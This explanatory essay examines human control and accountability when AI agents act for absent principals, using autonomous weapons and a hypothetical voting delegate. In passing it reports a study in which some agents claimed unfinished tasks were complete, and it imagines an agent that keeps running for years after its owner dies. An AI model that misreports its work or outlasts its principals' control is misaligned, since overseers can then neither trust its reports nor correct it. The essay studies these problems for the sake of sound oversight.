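# Human control and accountability when AI agents decide for absent principals

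## What does it mean for an AI agent to decide for someone who is absent?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with limited human involvement. Some agents write software or handle email, and others are weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes systems already in use that pick out and strike missiles, radars and warships after a human has switched them on. An agent's principal is the person or body in whose name and for whose purposes it acts. Principals are often absent, meaning that they do not judge the particular decision when the agent makes it, for example because a commander has lost the radio link, an official has four hundred files to sign before lunch, or a club member has handed over her vote in advance. Their absence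 makes it unclear how much control they keep and who answers for the result, and it makes mistakes harder to notice and correct.

People disagree about whether a machine can "decide" anything. For weapons, the ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch and to carry out the attack. But it also says that the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where, so something other than the user must determine those details. In the thin sense that matters for absent principals, an agent decides when its processing determines which action happens and no person determines it at that moment. This does not imply that the agent understands or intends anything.

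### The mandate, and who answers for it

A principal who expects to be absent has to give the agent a mandate beforehand that sets out what it may do. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on delegation to AI, lists the parts of a mandate as goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints, and adds that the principal creates it by an act of authorisation and can revoke it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with software that uses a person's online accounts, makes explicit that the account holder remains the principal and that the agent gains no privileges she did not already have.

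A mandate can go wrong even when the agent seems to follow it. The agent must translate the mandate into internal goals and policies, which may not match what the principal meant. Any mismatch affects the agent's later behaviour, and the principal cannot look inside the agent to check for one.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences. Liability is a narrower, legal duty to compensate or be punished. A minister may be accountable to parliament for a lawful mistake without being liable to anyone. Responsibility is the loosest of the three terms. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a forward-looking sense (duties that fall on whoever is in control) from a backward-looking one (answering for wrongful harm afterwards). It ties both to control,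 but adds that the law cannot declare someone in control just because it would be convenient to have someone to blame. The person must have been in control by some independent test, which an absent principal may fail.

Access rights are enough to give software authority, but accountability is harder to pass on because it requires somebody who can face consequences. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in its definition of good delegation. The ICRC holds that commanders cannot hand the legal judgement of an attack to a machine process, and that they stay accountable for it.

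### Ways of being absent

Many absent principals exercised their judgement earlier. A commander who fixes a type of target, an area and a time limit, for example, decides before she knows the facts of any particular strike. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this anticipatory oversight. Someone watching an agent at work asks whether a particular decision was acceptable, whereas someone setting limits in advance has to ask whether those limits adequately constrain the decisions the agent could make. This is demanding for weapons. The ICRC wants users to assess, at the moment of activation, whether every possible strike across the whole area and period would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and a strike.

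A principal who is out of contact may know that something has gone wrong and be unable to act on it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines an air-to-air missile for use where the enemy has cut communications. A commander authorises force, an operator launches, the missile's seeker looks for a target, and nobody can overrule it. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on such weapons, argues that a human authorises existing radar-guided missiles in the same way and remains accountable. The comparison seems fair for a short flight, but it gets weaker the longer an agent stays out, because more can change between the authorisation and the strike. The policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to break off or obtain further input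 from its operator, so a weapon with no link must break off. The policy may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

People can also be absent in effect while at their desks, if they approve a system's outputs without exercising judgement. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, cites reports of officers who approved a targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic, and they neither examined nor understood how the system classified people. Sometimes a system's speed alone leaves no time for judgement. Today's automated systems act in milliseconds, whereas Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be a malfunction in 1983, had 30 minutes to decide, according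 to the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*.

Some principals are groups, such as an electorate or a membership, and have no single judgement that could be present or absent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on access rights for agents, treats group delegation as valid only if several principals authorise it, for instance a fixed number of the total. This works well for a bank account with two signatories. In a large membership, however, a majority may bind people who voted against the mandate, and a statement of what "the principal" wanted may not be true of any individual member.

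### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop". A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a standard definition of out-of-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force without any human input or interaction.

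The phrase "in the loop" comes from engineering. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) find what may be one of its earliest forms in a diagram of remotely supervised machinery, where signals run from sensors to a controller and commands run back to the moving parts. A human in that circuit is literally in a loop. Software that ranks applicants for a benefit has no such return path. When people apply the phrase to that software, its meaning shifts towards the office sense of being kept informed, which does not normally require a person to do anything.

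Baum and Laux try to preserve the distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop by replacing the image of a loop with a causal test. A human in the loop is a gate, because the process yields no decision without her contribution. A human on the loop is a switch, because the process runs by default and she can stop it or change its output. "The computer acts if you approve" describes a gate, and "the computer acts unless you veto it in time" describes a switch. This test is much clearer, but it still describes only the human's position in the process. The officer who approves a target every twenty seconds counts as in the loop but oversees nothing. A well-prepared person on the loop, with the information, time and authority to step in, may protect people better.

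Some civilian evidence suggests the same. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its coding agent. Experienced users shifted from approving each step towards automatic approval, but they interrupted more often when something seemed unusual. Under these labels, they moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". They may not have caught more mistakes by interrupting more often, but it would be odd to call this change simply a loss of control.

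The label also depends on which loop one means. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI ethics, observes that "loop" can cover anything from strategic decisions to real-time tasks. The Phalanx, for example, is a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. When more threats arrive than a human can track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode. She is in the loop for the switch but not for the shots that follow. She is also only one of the people who shaped those shots. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* argues that focusing on the operator alone overlooks the designers and the planner who brought the weapon into that environment.

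Horowitz wants the phrase "human in the loop" used less, as do Wilson and colleagues, but for nearly opposite reasons. Horowitz thinks it suggests a continuous supervision that even conventional weapons lack, and that the US military is slowed down by a mistaken belief that policy requires a human in the loop. The policy actually requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Wilson and colleagues think the phrase makes products look safer than they are. They also argue that a nominal human approver can deprive people of some rights under the EU's data protection law, because those rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Since critics of AI oversight and a defender of autonomous weapons both find the phrase misleading, it probably carries little information. The theory of meaningful human control does not depend on it either. A contributor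 to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law writes that the idea never required a human to pull the trigger for every shot.

### A drone and a voting delegate

Two invented cases help compare the military and civilian problems. In one, a commander authorises a drone to strike air-defence radars within a 100-square-kilometre area for two hours. In the other, an AI delegate votes on budgets on behalf of an association's 10,000 members.

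The first step is to set the mandate. The commander has chosen her target type well. The ICRC counts military radars as military objectives by nature, so their legal status is likely to stay the same from launch to strike. Their surroundings are less stable, and she has to ask who might be near any radar in a ten-by-ten-kilometre area at any minute of the two hours. A smaller area or a shorter time would make that easier to answer. The association's general meeting adopts its mandate by majority vote, instructing the delegate to keep the annual fee down, protect the youth programme and report back after a year. This mandate is too vague for the delegate to know whether the low fee or the youth programme takes priority when the association can't afford both.

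The drone then compares its sensor readings with a stored target profile and strikes when they match. Suppose that jamming cuts the link after half an hour, and that in the second hour displaced families camp beside a radar. The commander may hear of it from a patrol, but she can do nothing. This example departs from common practice, since the ICRC notes that a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time. On the ICRC's reading of the law, the attack on that radar began when she activated the drone, before the families arrived, so her legal judgement has to cover what she could reasonably have foreseen at that point. The delegate processes a long draft budget in seconds and votes for a version that keeps the fee unchanged and cuts the youth programme. All the members can be reached by email, but hardly any of them are paying attention.

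People review the agent's decisions afterwards. If the drone returns, or transmitted its log before the link failed, officers can compare the log with imagery and tighten the next mandate. The members can read the delegate's record, question the board, vote again and rewrite the mandate. They can also revoke it, though a collective principal must first settle whether one member may withdraw her own vote or a majority is needed. Both reviews rely on records that may mislead because, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* points out, the trace an agent leaves can differ from its true internal state.

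| | Radar drone | Budget delegate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can anyone undo the result? | No | Largely, until the association spends the money |
| Time to step in | Moments, and none once the link fails | Days or weeks between vote and payment |
| Who suffers from a mistake? | Mostly people near the target | Mostly members, plus some staff and users of services |
| Did they consent? | No | Members accepted the association's rules; outsiders did not |

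The harder a decision is to reverse, the more the principal has to control it in advance. Tomašev and colleagues ask for stricter safeguards on tasks whose effects nobody can undo. Members who can overturn a vote can give a loose mandate and review the result carefully. The commander can't rely on later review, because once the link is gone, nearly all the control she will ever have lies in the mandate. The mandate also matters more when the agent acts quickly, because a right to intervene is worth little without time to use it.

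Consent also matters because the people harmed by a decision may not be the delegate's principals. The members who suffer from a bad budget are principals, so they have a motive to watch the delegate and a standing right to complain. A family beside the radar had no say in the mandate, and the commander's authorisation cannot substitute for its consent. The family also has no part in the review. Its safety depends on the law of armed conflict and on people willing to enforce it.

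The delegate's mistakes may be easier to reverse than the drone's but harder to recognise. Imagery can often show whether the drone hit a radar, though not whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. Whether a budget served 10,000 people well is largely a matter of preference, and Tomašev and colleagues expect tasks of that sort to need repeated human feedback.

### What human delegates have that software lacks

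Armies, law firms and parliaments have always relied on people who decide for others elsewhere. Economists call the central difficulty the principal-agent problem: the agent has its own motives and may withhold information. Human institutions limit the problem with rules, such as agency law, which determines when an agent's act binds the principal, and with threats. An officer who exceeds her orders risks a court-martial, a negligent lawyer can lose his licence, and an elected representative can lose her seat. These people can also understand the purpose of an instruction and ask the principal about it when it no longer fits the situation.

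These supports are weak or absent for AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, and that problems come from goals that people specified badly. Such agents also tend to comply with any request that does not trigger a safety filter, whereas a lieutenant might have radioed back, and they have no career, licence or liberty to lose.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) extends the last point to a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there is no responsible person to find. The paper's precedent is maritime law, which lets a court arrest and sell a ship whose owner is too distant to sue. A court might likewise seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. This could compensate a victim if there are funds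 to seize, but is less likely to deter harm. Selling a ship hurts its owner, who will choose the next captain more carefully, whereas the ownerless agent has no such person behind it. Seizure would achieve nothing for the radar drone, which belongs to a state and may not survive its mission, and any punishment would have to fall on a human.

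## What makes human control meaningful when nobody is watching?

According to the philosopher Wood (2026), Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" when he urged the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons. In its 2013 papers, the group called for such control over "individual attacks". It added that people who merely press a fire button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, do not have it. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre observed in 2015 that armies have tried to keep weapons under appropriate human control since the bow and arrow.

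Many states liked the phrase "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute this partly to its simplicity, since governments can discuss it without technical knowledge. But the phrase gave engineers and commanders little idea of what to do. Negotiators at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons now use "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which also leaves open what engineers and commanders should do.

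### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the most influential attempt to define "meaningful human control". It starts from the observation that a person in the loop may control very little.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of ordinary responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic may see someone in trouble in the street and accept that she ought to help, but be unable to go out because her phobia blocks a strong reason. A brainwashed person responds to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and apply versions of both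 requirements to the whole process.

The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to them. To make "respond" precise, they borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Take the fact that children are present at a target. A system tracks it if two statements hold:

- If children were present, the system would register their presence.
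- If no children were present, the system would not register any.

The system must also act on the fact as its principals' reasons require, and act differently if those reasons change. A good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that correctly separated wolves from huskies in every picture, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. They don't demand perfection, so software that works with probabilities can pass if it is reliable enough for its purpose.

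The reasons can come from someone other than the operator. An automated car should follow the traffic rules that a public authority has set, even if its driver disagrees with them. The reasons can also be bad. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the attack as under her control. This makes sense because her control is what makes her culpable.

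The tracing condition requires an outcome to be traceable to at least one responsible person. It is modeled on the case of a drunk driver, who is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink, even if he could no longer drive carefully when it happened. For an autonomous system, the responsible person might be a designer, a commander or a user. They must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. The same person must meet both requirements, so it isn't enough for programmers to know a weapon's limits while commanders accept responsibility for it.

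Neither condition requires anyone to be operating the system at the time. Tracking depends on what the system would do in various circumstances, and tracing depends on what somebody understood, possibly days earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, who thinks a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. They agree with the legal scholar Mark Roorda that control does not require the human to be close in space or time.

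But they reject Roorda's further suggestion that following NATO's targeting procedures is enough. A general who deploys such a weapon has to judge its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, its resistance to enemy tampering, the training of its crew and whether anyone could switch it off. Rules can require her to make these judgments even if she is unable to. They conclude that no robotic weapon of 2018 would be under meaningful human control if it could start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment.

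### Which reasons should an agent respond to?

An action can have many reasons behind it. Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes an example from Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio in which a car steers right because its driver intends to leave the motorway. She also wants to get home, sleep early and do well in her job. Her intention to steer right is a proximal reason, which is simple and close to the act. Her plans, her values and the duties of her role are distal reasons. An absent principal usually has no intention about the particular act, so an agent must rely mostly on distal reasons.

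Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a car should not obey a proximal reason that conflicts with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy takes manual control of her car and then fails to slow down for an obstruction. The car takes control back because her wish to drive now conflicts with her safety.

Veluwenkamp points out that the word "reason" is ambiguous. It can mean a motivating reason, which is the belief and desire that lead someone to act, or a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has only a motivating reason. The difference matters more for a drone deciding whether to strike. Suppose a commander wants a radar destroyed and believes the houses beside it are empty, but families have moved back in. A drone that tracked her motivating reasons would strike, while one that tracked normative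 reasons would hold fire.

Veluwenkamp argues that the reasons that matter for control are normative ones, meaning good reasons to act. A drug addict responds very well to her cravings but can't respond to her good reasons for stopping. If that is why she isn't in control, a theory that explains control as responsiveness to reasons must also be about good reasons.

In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) replies with the example of a gambling addict who tells his automated car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. The same worry applies to a voting delegate. If it voted for whatever was truly best for an association, against its members' wishes, it would be their guardian rather than their delegate. Normative reasons seem to matter more when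 the principal's mistake would harm outsiders, such as the families near the radar. When the principals mainly risk their own money, their actual wishes should count for more.

Veluwenkamp's reading also makes it harder to say who is responsible. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. If saving lives is a reason for the commander, it is also one for the drone's designer, so we cannot tell which of them was in control from the fact that the drone tracks it. The solution Veluwenkamp finds most plausible is to use tracking only to judge the system's behaviour, and tracing to determine who answers for it. That seems right, and it keeps the account usable for people who disagree about moral theory.

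Even the right reasons may not settle what to do. Kozlovski borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, yet it would be strange to call them exactly equal. An association that wants both a low fee and a youth programme may face a similar choice, and an instruction to "track the members' reasons" will not resolve it. Some theorists think the software should then make no recommendation, although Kozlovski warns that the software may be of little use if such cases are common. A budget delegate has time to ask the members, but a drone without a link cannot ask anyone, so its sensible default is not to strike.

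### Four properties for engineers

Tracking and tracing are still far from a specification an engineer could work to. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) proposes four properties to close some of that gap. For the radar drone and the budget delegate, they might require the following.

| Property | Radar drone | Budget delegate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which the system may operate | Uninhabited ground only | Annual budgets, but not expelling members or selling the clubhouse |
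| Compatible representations in the people and the AI | Commander and software mean the same objects by "military radar" | Members and software count the same spending as "youth programme" |
| Responsibility in proportion to a person's ability and authority to control the system | The commander who answers for the mission can shorten or cancel it | The treasurer who answers for the votes can suspend the delegate |
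| Explicit links between the AI's actions and people aware of their responsibility | The strike log names whoever set the target profile and the area | Each recorded vote cites the relevant part of the mandate and who approved it |

The explicit domain extends an idea from the car industry, where manufacturers define the roads and conditions in which automated driving is meant to work. Kozlovski notes that it could also settle the casino case, by excluding a passenger's reasons for choosing a destination from what the car should consider.

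For absent principals, the rule that responsibility must match ability and authority may matter most, because it stops an organisation from simply naming someone to take the blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that scores applicants' facial expressions, words and tone of voice, then sends the employer a list of those who passed, with no explanation of the scores. She has the authority to reject the list but hardly any ability to judge it. The four properties are a sensible checklist, but they came from structured brainstorming among researchers from several fields, and trials would have to show whether systems with them are easier to control.

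### Overseeing an agent in advance

Meaningful control is harder with AI agents because they take so many small steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical research leader whose agent answers messages and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She would have no reason to use the agent if she had to approve each item, but she could miss what matters to her if she only looked at totals afterwards. Over a week, the agent declines many meetings, each for a good proximal reason such as a full calendar. Most of the declined requests come from students, who tend to ask at short notice. The agent has handled every proximal reason well but ignored a distal one, her commitment to supervising students.

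Baum and colleagues think that the principal should oversee such an agent mainly before and after it acts. They develop the anticipatory oversight that Baum and Laux had named into a procedure, in which the principal writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content:

- purposes, with priorities for when they conflict;
- boundaries on the actions, tools, data and contacts the agent may use;
- considerations, such as values and role duties, for cases that the rules do not settle;
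- escalation triggers, which tell the agent when to hand a decision to a person.

A trigger might be high uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes or a drift in the pattern of decisions. The secretary could stop and ask once it had turned down three students in a week. A human can therefore still intervene, but on terms the principal set beforehand. This also requires that someone can be reached, so it does not work for a drone that has lost its communications link.

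After each period of work, the principal inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. She may discover commitments she had never put into words, as the research leader does when she sees who was left without supervision. This works only if the agenda can express reasons with exceptions, a busy person can read the records, and revisions reach the agent promptly. According to Baum and colleagues, current agents do not appear to meet these requirements. They cite, among other evidence, a study of live agents in which some reported tasks as complete when they were not. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight, people should hold off deploying them until it is possible.

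Baum and colleagues also consider whether the procedure would produce an illusion of control. An organisation could keep reassuring agendas, inspection records and revision histories up to date without controlling anything. They concede that their proposal doesn't prevent this. They claim only that it makes the pretence easier to spot, because a reader can check whether the agenda contains real reasons and whether anyone compared the agent's conduct with it. An agenda that hasn't changed after months of inspection would be a fair warning sign.

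Moral luck is a subtler problem, because two principals may write equally careful agendas and only one may face a case that hers doesn't cover. It seems unfair to treat her as the worse overseer. Baum and colleagues answer that both principals owe an explanation for any harm their role required them to guard against, whether or not they were at fault. Luck affects only whether the explanation ends in a justification, an excuse or blame. In theory, this keeps bad luck from counting as a fault. In practice, people will probably demand an explanation only from the unlucky principal, and they will read her agenda already knowing which case it missed.

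Baum and colleagues limit their proposal to cases with a single human principal, leaving out those with several principals or an institution as principal, so it does not yet fit an association of 10,000 members.

### Passing and failing

Suppose the commander sends her drone over a salt flat that surveillance shows to be empty and that nobody could reach during the twenty-minute mission. The drone attacks one type of military radar and breaks off if it detects people or vehicles nearby. She has watched tests on similar ground, knows how often it overlooks people, and accepts that she will have to answer for the result. Then the link fails, and nobody is watching. Both conditions still hold, because the drone would behave differently if someone were standing beside the radar, and its actions can be traced to a person who understood both the machine and her own responsibility.

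In a version that fails, the mission lasts two hours over inhabited country, and the sensor that detects people does not work in dust. The engineers know this and assume that the commander's staff will allow for it. The commander knows that she is responsible but believes that the sensor always works. When displaced families camp beside a radar in a dust storm, the drone strikes just as it would have if they were not there, so it fails the tracking condition. It also fails the tracing condition, because the knowledge and the sense of responsibility belong to different people. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

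If the commander had known about the sensor and launched anyway, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the drone tracked her reasons, bad as they were. Veluwenkamp would say that the drone failed to track the most important reason, the presence of the families, but that the outcome can still be traced directly to her. Veluwenkamp's description seems better because it lets us say both that the weapon was unfit for the mission and that she is to blame.

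The budget delegate is under meaningful human control if the general meeting ranks the youth programme above a low fee, caps any fee increase at five per cent, and tells the delegate to refer back any budget that cannot satisfy both. The treasurer also tests the delegate on old budgets, changing one figure at a time to see whether its vote changes as it should, and agrees to answer to members for how it votes. Once these steps are in place, members do not have to watch individual votes.

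Suppose instead that the association trains its delegate on past votes, in which members nearly always backed the board. The delegate learns to support any proposal with the board's name on it. For a year the board proposes sensible budgets, and the members are content. But the delegate has learned to rely on an incidental cue, like the snow in the background, and would have voted just as readily to abolish the youth programme. The members lost control without suffering any harm that might have alerted them, and nobody understood what the delegate was doing because nobody had tested it.

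### Too vague, too lax or too strict?

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report complaints that meaningful human control is ill-defined and gives designers no concrete guidance. Kozlovski asks whether "understanding" a system means knowing how it usually behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner workings. He also gives the usual defence, that the theory is deliberately vague so that people can adapt it to cars, clinics and weapons.

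That defence is only partly convincing, but some of the theory is measurable. The treasurer's test is to change a fact and check whether the behaviour changes, and engineers could do the same with a drone by running it through thousands of simulated scenes with and without people. The weight that a system gives to each reason is harder to score. Kozlovski points out that justice has no unit of measurement, and doubts that software could calculate the best response to a mutiny by giving every consideration a number. Tests can therefore show whether a drone responds to the presence of families, but not whether its designers struck the right balance between the families' safety and the military gain.

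Others object that the theory demands too little at the moment of action. Human Rights Watch has argued that people should control individual attacks as well as overall operations. Wood replies that this requirement is effectively a ban, which would also cover anti-missile systems that must fire faster than people can react. He argues that human control matters in the "policy loop", where people set the rules, rather than in the "firing loop", where a machine carries them out. An anti-tank weapon that confuses tanks with bulldozers can still be under control if its users keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are at home.

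Wood compares autonomous weapons with a grenade, which also cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Like Horowitz's comparison with existing missiles, this one gets weaker the longer a weapon operates. Wood accepts that precautions must grow with distance and time, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. But rules fixed at launch will not help the families who arrive in the second hour unless the drone can detect them or has already stopped. The critics' demand for real-time control is strongest for long missions in places where people move around.

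Having a human approve every strike would not necessarily make control more meaningful. Wood contrasts systems that extend a person's will with systems to which people hand over their will. His main example of the second kind is decision-support software, whose recommendations an officer may come to accept without forming her own judgement.

Wood also thinks the tracking condition is too demanding for machines. His thermostat does what he wants without tracking any moral reason, such as the fact that a visiting colleague will fall ill in a cold room. If he forgets to turn up the heating, the fault is his, and the thermostat was still under his control. Part of this dispute is about what counts as the system. Kozlovski explains that the theory counts the people and procedures around a device as part of the system. A grenade can't respond to moral reasons, but a soldier can respond to them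 by considering who might be inside a building before throwing it. An absent commander can't do this after launching a drone, so either the drone must respond to those reasons or she must choose surroundings where it won't need to.

An AI agent's principal has to write down much of what a human colleague would already know. Expecting more of software than of human subordinates may seem unfair, since a commander does not write out her values for a lieutenant or test him on altered versions of old cases. Peter Drucker's classic advice to managers was to set goals and limits, leave the subordinate to work, and assess the results. Baum and colleagues reply that such delegation relies on a shared understanding that the manager can check. Training and life in the unit have taught the lieutenant much of what his commander cares about, and she can ask him whether he sees why an order matters. An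 AI agent lacks that shared experience, and talking to it may not change how it behaves later.

This reply is stronger for some agents than for others. A drone's target recogniser has only its target profiles, whereas a language model has learned many ordinary human expectations from its training text. Baum and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which language models did well on tidy ethical examples but had trouble picking out the morally important details from a noisy description. Newer models may be better at this, and if so, their principals could leave more unsaid.

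## Is anyone morally to blame for an outcome that nobody chose?

A careful principal can still bring about a death that nobody wanted. Suppose the commander sends her drone on the twenty-minute mission over the salt flat. Surveillance shows nobody there, but a salt worker is asleep beside the radar under a reflective sheet that hides his body heat. The link fails, the drone's detector misses him, and the strike kills him. The engineers had tested the detector as the rules required and reported how often it missed people. Reviewers had approved the drone, and the commander had read the reports and followed every procedure. Whatever the law says about liability, it is hard to name anyone who deserves moral blame.

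### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this. *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with ordinary machines. The operator learns from a manual what a machine will do, so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator, and responsibility passes with it. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

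Learning machines upset this arrangement because their behaviour depends partly on what they have learned since leaving the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores images of the ground it crosses and estimates of how difficult each stretch was, then uses them to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that caused this. The programmer chose a sensible algorithm and implemented it correctly, and the rover was acting on experience it had gained on Mars.

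Nobody dies in that example. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers a much worse one, in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, with full knowledge that they want to surrender. Together, the two papers support the following argument:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and knew the relevant facts.
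2. The programmers of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. The commander who deploys it cannot do so either.
4. The machine itself cannot be to blame.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So nobody is to blame, although the harm calls for blame.

Sparrow compares programmers to parents, whom we don't hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The commander is a harder case, because an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, having accepted that risk. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, since the commander's orders influence its actions but do not determine them. He also argues that we can blame a machine only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires real suffering. Docking a robot's wages or destroying it would be punishment only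 if it could suffer in a way that might move us to pity. He likens such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too immature to bear the blame themselves.

Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines, so it must change its moral practice and laws. Sparrow instead concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon that typically kills without anyone being responsible. He argues that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, as a minimal form of respect for the enemy.

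Sparrow's argument may not apply to the radar drone. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons, and like them, a drone that matches sensor readings to a target profile has no ends of its own. Matthias's argument requires only that a machine be unpredictable, so it covers the drone and most AI agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends it to agents that commit what would be crimes, on the grounds that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over them. But blame doesn't require complete control. A dog's owner doesn't have it, and we still blame her if she knows that the dog bites and lets it run loose in a playground.

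Few people dispute premise 4, that the machine cannot be to blame. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes a proposal by the philosopher Christian List to treat some AI systems like organised groups, which can bear a form of moral and legal responsibility. The proposal might one day suit a sophisticated agent, but blaming the drone's detector would be pointless.

### Blaming the decision to delegate

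The most direct reply denies premise 3, that the commander lacked control. Although she could not control the strike, she could have kept the drone on the ground. On this view, people who deploy a machine they know to be unpredictable are responsible for what it does. The tracing condition for meaningful human control relies on the same idea.

This reply works well for reckless launches. Its standard example is the drunk driver, who had already done something wrong when he got into the car. But the commander did nothing wrong when she launched over a salt flat that appeared empty. Tracing therefore shows that she is responsible for the launch, but not that she deserves blame for the death.

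Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, separates the question of who a harm is attributable to from the question of whether those people are blameworthy. Porter accepts that people sometimes lack control and knowledge when an autonomous system causes harm, but denies that they therefore escape responsibility. Losing direct control is part of delegating. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting, for example, no longer controls how the assistant does it.

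Porter treats the system as a proxy with principals at three levels: the commander who hands over the task, the regulators or reviewers who approve the system for such tasks, and the developers who "bind" it by setting its goals and limits. Because the system acts in their place and with their authority, Porter holds that its effects are as attributable to them as if they had acted personally. This relationship matters because starting something does not by itself make a person responsible for all its consequences. Someone who organises a cricket match, for example, is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder.

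Principals are not to blame for harm their AI agents cause if they meet three conditions. They must not have been negligent. They must have weighed the risk morally, considering, for example, whether the danger falls unfairly on people who gain nothing from it. And their purpose in delegating must have been good enough to justify the risk. Principals who fail to meet any one of these conditions are to blame, even for harm they could not reasonably have foreseen.

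The last test is strict. In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta takes her self-driving car to the supermarket, and it hits a child who runs out between parked cars. Porter suggests she may be to blame if she delegated the driving only for convenience. That seems harsh if the car drives more safely than she does, although its safety might then count as a good reason for using it. For the commander, the test is whether destroying the radar was worth the risk of killing someone nearby. This is a better test than whether she completed the required steps, because an army can follow its procedures perfectly while pursuing a trivial objective.

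### Machine "choices" and many hands

Premises 2 and 3 are persuasive partly because of how people talk about autonomy. If "the drone chose the target", its makers and users seem to have played no part. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that objections like Sparrow's rest on an incoherent idea of what an autonomous weapon is. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) make the related point that when people move out of the loop of a particular task, the wider system still depends on those who develop, deploy, use and regulate it.

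The salt worker's death involved many human choices. Someone decided how closely a warm shape had to resemble a person before the drone would break off. A more cautious setting would have saved more lives but led the drone to abandon more missions. Someone else decided what rate of missed people was acceptable, and whether to test the detector on people under reflective sheets. Saying "the drone failed to see him" leaves out these choices. But identifying them does not show that any of them was wrong.

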